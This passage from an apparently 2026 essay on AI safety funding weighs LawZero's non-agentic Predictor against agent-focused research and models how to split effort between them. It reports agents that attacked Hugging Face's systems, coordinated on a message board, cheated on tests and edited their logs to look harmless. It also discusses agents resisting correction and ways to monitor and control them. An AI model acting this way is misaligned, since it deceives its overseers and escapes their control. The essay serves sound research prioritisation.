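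LawZero's researchers reply that training never rewards such a choice. They also expect a hidden planner either to show up in the Explainer's written reasoning or to cause a pattern of errors that increases the loss. They admit that this doesn't fully solve the problem, since the network could contain information that never appears in words. Their reply is a good reason to expect fewer hidden goals than in today's agents, especially if Bengio is right that imitation and reinforcement learning caused the incidents of 2026. It is much less convincing as a guarantee, because a hidden planner is a shared cause that could produce all 20 underestimates.

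Another objection is that Scientist AI may be less capable than agents, which can run experiments and learn from the results. The researchers reply that the scaffold can search the web, run programs and gather data for the Predictor. A program that chooses which temperature to test next, as in the glue example, could fit these rules if it were judged only on whether it improved predictions. The researchers also argue, but haven't tested, that the Predictor should be able to learn as much as a language model because the rewritten data keeps all the information in the original text.

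According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of forecasts, but customers also want finished work. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in AI coding. The Predictor could learn from fixed records of which programs passed their tests, but developers couldn't reward it for what its own answers achieve, so it will probably lag behind agents on long practical tasks. This matters less if it serves as a guardrail, because a guardrail can often recognise a dangerous action without being able to do the agent's job.

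Users could also turn the Predictor into part of an agent. A company could list a thousand possible actions and ask the Predictor how likely each one is to double profits. A short program could then carry out the action with the highest probability. The whole system would be an agent that pursues profit using the Predictor's knowledge of how people would respond, even if every answer were honest. Tallinn raised essentially this objection in 2011. Economic pressure towards agents makes it likely that someone will try this.

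LawZero accepts that people may build agents this way and is researching how to do it safely. Its researchers want any goals to be written in code that people can read and audit, and they want the guardrail to be able to block actions. This would be an improvement on a goal hidden among billions of connections, though a readable goal may still be a bad one. Fornasiere and colleagues also want to restrict access and suggest that the public should not be able to ask how agents would behave. That rule might block the company's question about profits, since profits depend on what customers do. It would also block many harmless questions about markets and public policy, which would give users a strong reason to want it relaxed. None of these limits would help if someone stole the Predictor and ran it without the scaffold.

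### Questions to put to any such proposal

Other groups will probably offer their own designs for capable AI without agency. A funder could ask:

1. Which harms does the safety argument cover? The developers should be able to describe a realistic disaster that could happen even if every assumption holds.
2. What decides which version people use? The answer should include how the company chooses between finished models, because customer ratings can bring back selection for effects.
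3. How often do errors happen together? If two errors each occur in 10% of tests, they should coincide in about 1% of tests if they are independent. If they coincide in 8%, they almost certainly share a cause.
4. Does the finished system match the one in the safety argument? A different starting model or an extra round of training may make the argument irrelevant.
5. How well does it perform against an ordinary model with the same data and computing power? Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much capability the safety costs.
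6. Who can attach it to other software, and what happens if someone steals it? Restrictions in the scaffold protect only people who use the official version.
7. What result would persuade the developers to abandon the design? They should say so before running the test, while they still don't know how it will turn out.

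## Dividing research effort between agents and tools

A funder who splits a budget into "agents" and "tools" would have no obvious place for a grant to test LawZero's Predictor. The Predictor is a tool, but it would first be used to monitor other companies' agents, and if it worked well enough, some companies might use it instead of an agent. It helps to compare three kinds of work: making agents safer, making tools safer, and making it less likely that advanced AI will consist of agents.

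### Why agents might come first

Herd would put agents first because the danger from them is more serious and easier to understand, and because researchers will probably have to get their predictions about agents right within the first few tries. Being easy to understand matters less to a funder than to a campaigner, because a danger that everybody can picture will probably attract researchers anyway.

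Herd's argument about the first few tries is about when research has to be done. A hospital whose survival model harms patients can find the fault in its records and fix the next version, so some research on tools can wait until faults appear. People get no second version of an agent that can stop them from correcting it, so the research has to come before the agent does. In the incidents of 2026, people removed the agents from Hugging Face's systems within days and OpenAI changed its training afterwards, so trial and error still works for today's agents. Herd's argument applies in full only to agents good enough to escape correction. Nobody can experiment on those yet, so researchers have to study weaker ones and find out how far the results carry over.

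Ngo's reason is arithmetical. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, he argues that it is generally easier to lower the absolute chance of an event the more likely the event is:

10% of a 50% risk = 5 percentage points

90% of a 5% risk = 4.5 percentage points

Ngo compared Drexler's AI services with unified agents that pursue open-ended goals, and thought the services much less likely to cause an existential catastrophe. If he is right, slightly reducing the risk from agents could achieve more than nearly eliminating the risk from services. He also expected such agents to overtake the services eventually, because they would have a more efficient internal structure and would work harder at improving themselves. Making the services safe would then help only until the agents overtook them.

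The comparison leaves out what each reduction costs. Suppose cutting the larger risk by a tenth costs $500 million, and cutting the smaller one by nine tenths costs $50 million. Work on the smaller risk then achieves nine times as much per dollar. Ngo allows for this by making an exception if research on services is significantly more tractable, and he says he is less confident of this claim than of his others. A risk may also be large because nobody knows how to reduce it. His arithmetic shows that a 90% cut to a small risk can achieve less than a 10% cut to a larger one, but that isn't enough to decide where the money should go.

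According to Ngo, Drexler wanted safety researchers to study which combinations of designs, tasks and selection pressures lead a system of AI services into risky behaviour. He also wanted them to treat safety as a long series of adjustments, without having to get everything right at once. Ngo had doubts about Drexler's forecast but thought this research agenda was the most valuable part of Drexler's work.

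### Why tools might deserve more than their share of the danger

Karnofsky used to worry less about agents because he expected a general-purpose tool, once it existed, to help solve the rest of the problem. Whether that justifies waiting depends on how long people would have the tool before dangerous agents arrived. Suppose the agents are ten years away and the tool makes safety researchers ten times as productive. If the tool arrives after eight years, the last two years produce as much research as twenty years without it, and the early work looks like a poor use of money. If the tool arrives six months before the agents, those months produce five years' worth of research, about half of what the researchers had already done without it.

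In 2026 AI speeds up research, but most of the help comes from agents. For example, METR's investigators relied on one of the models they were investigating. Safety researchers lack help they can trust, and a faulty assistant could spoil every project that relies on it. Karnofsky's argument therefore now supports building tools that can check safety research.

Bengio argues that people can't choose a safer alternative to agents until somebody has built one. If a government wanted to ban certain agents, banks and hospitals would object that they had nothing to replace them with. A useful alternative would make the ban much less disruptive, and a few companies might switch even without a ban. The value of this research depends on whether the alternative works and whether anyone adopts it. For example, if a design has a one in five chance of working, and a working version would lower the chance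 that advanced AI is agentic by 5 percentage points, the expected reduction is one percentage point.

LawZero also argues that training AI assistants to please users teaches them to "care" about the consequences of their own outputs, which leads to both flattery and unintended goals. If that is right, a chatbot that praises a user's delusion and an agent that cheats on a test share a cause, so studying the chatbot also helps researchers understand the agent.

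### How much carries over

Yudkowsky made a much broader claim of this kind in his 2012 *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, where he wrote that building a safe planning tool would take almost the same talents and skills as building a safe agent. Both programs need a predictive model of the world, and in both cases developers must make sure the program correctly identifies its user in that model. But he allowed that a team that knew its program would never modify itself would care less about hiring someone experienced in the mathematics of systems that reason about themselves.

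Research on agents and research on tools can require the same skills without producing results that apply to both. A heart surgeon could retrain as a brain surgeon much faster than a lawyer could, but a better heart valve is no use in brain surgery. Shared skills may be enough for doctoral students, who can change subject later without much difficulty. A funder pays for results and needs to know how many of them apply to both kinds of system, which varies a good deal between fields.

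Interpretability, which tries to work out what a network is doing from its internal activity, carries over well between tools and agents. The same trained network often runs both a chat window and an agent, so a discovery about the network applies to both. But an agent's plans can also be recorded outside the network, in its notes or in messages to other agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared their plans on a message board, so researchers who could interpret one network perfectly would still have missed much of how the group worked.

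Some research on honesty applies to both tools and agents. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual catalogue of the field, notes that some work on lie detection counts a statement as a lie only if the model intends to deceive, while other work tests only whether the model states something it believes to be false. The second approach suits a medical advice line as well as an agent. But agents can also deceive without stating anything, which a detector that reads only sentences wouldn't catch. One agent, for example, edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

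Of the kinds of alignment research, evaluation carries over least between tools and agents. Some tests do carry over, such as whether a model knows how to grow a virus, which produces much the same result for a chatbot and an agent. But a model often complies with harmful requests more readily when it runs as an agent than when it runs as a chatbot, so passing a chat test is weak evidence about the agent. A test of whether a system can copy itself to another computer has no real counterpart for a tool.

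Task specification means making sure that developers reward the task people want done. A company that scores a chatbot on users' ratings and one that scores an agent on delivery records make the same mistake, because both reward a measure that can differ from the result they want. A better way to check rewards would help both. The website of *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* links 24 research agendas to the difficulty of specifying what people value, a problem that tools and agents share, and 6 to the tendency to resist shutdown or modification, which is peculiar to agents. Some agendas are much larger than others, so these counts are only a rough guide to effort. Specification work on agents is more likely to help tools than the reverse, because a specification tight enough for an agent that spends days looking for loopholes will also do for a program that summarises letters,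 while one written for the program is often too loose for the agent.

Nobody has measured across the field how much of the benefit of research on tools carries over to agents. Yudkowsky seems mostly right about the skills but only partly right about the results. For a typical project on tools, 30% seems a reasonable guess, though 10% and 50% are also plausible.

### A simple calculation

Let p be the chance that advanced AI is agentic, A the chance of a catastrophe if it is, and T the chance of one if it isn't. Then:

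total risk = p × A + (1 − p) × T

For example, if p = 0.9, A = 0.2 and T = 0.02, agents contribute 0.18 to the total risk and tools contribute 0.002. A project that cuts the danger from agents by 1% lowers the total by 0.0018. To match that with the same effort, a project that only makes tools safer would have to cut the danger from tools by 90%.

Work that lowers p is very different, even though much of it consists of building tools. Each percentage point off p replaces a 20% risk with a 2% risk in one case out of a hundred:

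0.01 × (0.20 − 0.02) = 0.0018

This equals the saving from a 1% cut in the danger from agents, as does the one expected point from the imaginary design with a one in five chance of working. So someone who thinks research on tools is nearly worthless and someone who thinks it is as valuable as research on agents may both be right, because the first is picturing a more accurate translation program and the second a replacement for agents.

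These inputs are easy to multiply and have no other merit. The table shows what happens when they change.

| p | A | T | Risk from agents | Risk from tools | How many times as effective tool-only work must be | Cut in agent risk that equals one point off p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.180 | 0.002 | 90 | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 10 | 1.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.045 | 0.002 | 22.5 | 0.7% |
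| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.180 | 0.010 | 18 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 1 | 0% |

Agents dominate in every row except the last, where a funder thinks they are neither more dangerous nor more likely than tools. In that case, lowering p achieves nothing. If tools were more dangerous than agents, lowering p would do harm.

The values of p and A must refer to the same systems. Nearly everyone expects developers to sell agents that work for days without supervision, so p is high for those agents, but most of them will lack both the freedom and the strategic awareness that make Carlsmith's agents frightening. Combining the high p of ordinary coding agents with the high A of Carlsmith's agents would exaggerate the risk.

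If only A is uncertain, a funder who can't decide between 5% and 35% can use 20% and get the same result. But A and p may be linked, because people will use fewer agents if agents turn out to be very dangerous. Suppose it's equally likely that A is 35% and p is 0.8, or that A is 5% and p is 1. The average risk from agents is then 0.165, a little less than the 0.18 you get by multiplying the average A by the average p.

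### Tools in a world full of agents

A worse fault in the formula is that it multiplies T by the small chance that agents never arrive, even though people will go on using tools after they have agents. If a company sells coding agents in 2030, there will still be addictive chatbots, self-fulfilling forecasts and software that designs viruses.

Suppose instead that tools bring their 2% risk whatever happens, and agents add their 20% if they arrive. Ignoring the small chance of two catastrophes, the total is:

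total risk = p × A + T

Agents still account for 0.18, but tools now account for 0.02, ten times as much as before. To be equally valuable, tool-only work now has to be 9 times as effective as work on agents, down from 90 times under the earlier formula. This correction matters more than most changes to the inputs, and people who argue that tools can be ignored because agents are coming have usually left it out.

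The 2% may also be too low. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a panel of experts put the chance of catastrophic harm above 5% for each of 24 kinds of AI risk. For several, including weapons and cyberattacks, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power, the panel put it above 10% even if people took pragmatic measures against those risks. If T were 10%, tool-only work would need to be only 1.8 times as effective as work on agents.

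That figure probably overstates the case for alignment research on tools. Agents can also carry out cyberattacks, so tools don't account for all of the danger, and the panel's catastrophes may include events much smaller than a permanent loss of human control. More importantly, alignment research can't reduce most of the danger from misuse. If it could affect only a quarter of a 10% risk, the right value of T for dividing an alignment budget would be 2.5%. The remaining 7.5% is a strong reason to fund other defences, such as DNA screening.

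### Adding transfer and diminishing returns

Now let t be the share of a project's benefit that carries over to the other kind of system. The amount of risk that each kind of work can reduce is:

work on agents: 0.18 + t × 0.02

work on tools: 0.02 + t × 0.18

With t at 0.3, these come to 0.186 and 0.074, so a project on agents is worth about 2.5 times as much as an equally effective project on tools. Almost all of the change comes from counting how much tool research helps with agents. Counting how much agent research helps with tools adds little, because the risk from tools is much smaller.

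Early researchers usually take the easiest problems, so the thousandth researcher tends to achieve less than the first. A ratio of 2.5 to 1 therefore doesn't by itself justify putting all the effort into agents. A common way to represent these diminishing returns is to assume they are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of effort brings the same gain. Going from 10 to 20 researchers then helps as much as going from 100 to 200.

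Under that assumption, the value of one more researcher in a field is the field's weight divided by the number already there. The best split makes this value equal everywhere, since otherwise it would pay to move someone. For weights of 3 and 1 and a hundred researchers, the answer is 75 and 25:

3 ÷ 75 = 1 ÷ 25 = 0.04

The shares follow the weights. Applying the same rule to agents and tools gives the following.

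| Assumption | Weight of agent work | Weight of tool work | Ratio | Split of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and tools as alternatives, no transfer | 0.180 | 0.002 | 90 | 99% and 1% |
| Tools in use alongside agents, no transfer | 0.180 | 0.020 | 9 | 90% and 10% |
| The same, with 10% transfer | 0.182 | 0.038 | 4.8 | 83% and 17% |
| The same, with 30% transfer | 0.186 | 0.074 | 2.5 | 72% and 28% |
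| The same, with 50% transfer | 0.190 | 0.110 | 1.7 | 63% and 37% |

Agents receive most of the effort in every row, but the share for tools ranges from 1% to 37% even though the dangers of agents and tools stay the same. Funders who argue only about danger therefore leave out much of what determines the split.

The same scheme can include work that lowers p, but this requires a guess about how effective that work is. Suppose each doubling of effort on agents or on tools removes 5% of the risk it can reach, and each doubling of effort on alternatives to agents lowers p by 2 percentage points. With 30% transfer, the gains per doubling are 0.0093 for agents, 0.0037 for tools and 0.0040 for alternatives, so their shares of research effort are about 55%, 22% and 24%. If a doubling lowers p by only half a point, the share for alternatives falls to 7%. There is no good evidence for either the 2-point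 or the half-point guess, since no developer has yet given up selling an agent because a safer design was available.

Logarithmic returns are also a poor assumption for some projects. LawZero has to pay for training a large Predictor before it can learn much from it, and half the money would produce much less than half the value. For projects like that, a small share of the budget may achieve nothing, so a funder should either give enough for the project to work or not fund it.

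### How researchers divide their effort now

No one publishes a count of how many alignment researchers work on agents and how many work on tools. Lists of priorities, expert ratings and counts of papers are available, but each measures something slightly different.

*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda to which more than 100 people from 11 countries contributed, is mainly about general-purpose AI, including agents. It describes building more powerful agents as a core focus of AI developers. When researchers met in Singapore again in May 2026, they drew up ten principles for managing agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure that people can interrupt it. They also listed the use of non-agentic AI to monitor agents among their priorities, and they made society's resilience to misuse and accidents a separate research area. Attention has moved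 towards agents, but also towards some of the dangers of tools. An agenda this broad doesn't help a funder decide which topics to leave out.

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) ranked 76 research topics. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 specialists rated topics from 1 to 5 on importance and on tractability, defined as whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. Each topic's score was the product of its two average ratings, with a maximum of 25. The topic of monitoring agents built on language models ranked fourth, with 19.7, and was among those the specialists agreed on most. All the topics on interactions between several AI systems ranked in the top 30.

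Verifiable designs, a topic that includes predictors like LawZero's, ranked 45th with a score of 13.1. The specialists disagreed about it more than about any other topic. On a five-point scale, the standard deviation of their ratings was about 1.6 for importance and 1.7 for tractability, so some thought very highly of it and others thought it close to useless. The average doesn't show this split, so a funder would learn more by asking the two groups for their reasons than by looking at the rank.

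The ratings are weak evidence. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 people, and only about one in ten took part. Nine rated the monitoring of agents, twelve rated verifiable designs, and only three rated tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, which finished second. Respondents chose their own fields, so they may have favoured the work they do themselves. The tractability question also counts against anything that takes longer than two years or costs more than $10 million. LawZero has since raised far more than that, so the ranking is a poor guide to what its project can achieve now.

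The catalogue by the research group Arb Research is the best guide to the work actually being done. Arb estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff, mostly at AI companies, adjust models by training on their outputs, which shapes both chatbots and agents. The papers and posts listed for 2025 add up to about 200 on interpretability, which also serves both. About 100 are on topics that make sense mainly for agents, such as keeping control of a model that may be working against its developers, testing for autonomy, and getting an agent to accept correction, and two are listed under Scientist AI.

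These sums are rough, and sorting some of the entries took judgement. Arb Research says that its reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and aren't specialists in most of the subjects. Its catalogue leaves out misuse, policy and resilience, so it misses most of the work on the dangers of tools. One group it covers complained that the catalogue gave false titles for three of the group's outputs. Even so, clerical errors couldn't account for a fiftyfold difference between research on agents and research on one leading alternative.

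Much of the field's effort therefore goes to work that already applies to both agents and tools, so the choice between them is less stark than it seems in the debate. Work on making agents unnecessary looks neglected, but the counts come from 2025, and LawZero has received much more money since then. Another large grant to LawZero might now achieve less than paying an independent group to test its claims, for instance by checking how often the Predictor's errors share a cause.

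### From the whole field to one budget

The ideal shares apply to the whole field's research, so a funder who copies them without looking at what others are doing can make the balance worse. Suppose the right split is 72% on agents and 28% on tools, and the field has 90 researchers working on agents and 10 on tools. If a new funder hires ten people and assigns seven to agents and three to tools, the field ends up with 97 and 13, and only 12% of its effort goes to tools. If all ten work on tools, the share rises to 18%, which is closer but still too low. At the start, one more person on tools is worth about 3.6 times as much as one more on agents, even though agents are the greater danger.

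Some parts of each field are also more crowded than others. Hundreds of people train models to behave well on ordinary tasks, and many of the results go into products that companies would have improved anyway. Far fewer study agents that understand an attempt to correct them and have a reason to prevent it. A funder who thinks agents already get enough research may be thinking of the work on ordinary tasks and overlooking the problem that worries Herd and Carlsmith.

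A main focus can also easily become a sole focus. Even if tools warrant only 10% of the effort, a field of 500 people should have 50 working on them. Individual researchers don't have to split their own time in that proportion. Herd's decision to work only on futures with agents is consistent with a balanced field, provided that others choose differently. A doctoral student can spend five years on lie detection in chatbots without believing that chatbots are the main danger. A large foundation has less justification for specialising, because its choices account for much of how the field divides its work.

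### What should change the split

Transfer would be the easiest quantity to measure, and it strongly affects the result. Researchers could train a lie detector on a model's chat answers, then run it on records of the same model working as an agent. If the detector catches 40% of the lies in chat and 10% of those in the agent's records, about a quarter of the benefit has carried over. Repeating this for a dozen methods would replace a guess with a rough measurement. Transfer near 10% would lower the share for tools from 28% to 17%, and transfer near 50% would raise it to 37%.

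Good evidence that agents behave better should also shift money towards tools. METR thinks the risk from Anthropic's models is low mainly because of what they can't yet do, so a year without a disaster isn't enough. It would be much more persuasive if developers trained agents not to cheat, outsiders tested them on kinds of work the training hadn't covered, and the improvement lasted through several generations of more capable agents. If that evidence lowered A from 20% to 5%, the share for agents would drop from 72% to about 60%. If an agent kept its access to a company's computers for weeks while people tried to remove it, that would be a reason to shift money quickly towards research on agents.

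LawZero's first products, due in 2027, should change the estimate for alternatives to agents. If a predictor does useful work about as well as an ordinary model of the same cost, and its errors rarely coincide, a company might choose it over an agent. If it works only as a guardrail, it could still lower A, but a funder should stop counting on it to lower p. The same applies if customers try it and go back to agents.

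Political changes may matter sooner than technical ones. A law like the one Aguirre proposes, banning systems that are autonomous, general and superhuman all at once, would create demand for capable AI that complies with it. Research on such AI takes years, so funders should respond when a ban becomes likely rather than wait for it to pass.

If a careful trial found that novices with biological tools could complete most of the laboratory steps needed to make a dangerous virus, T would rise sharply. But most of the extra money should go to defences against engineered viruses, and little to alignment research.
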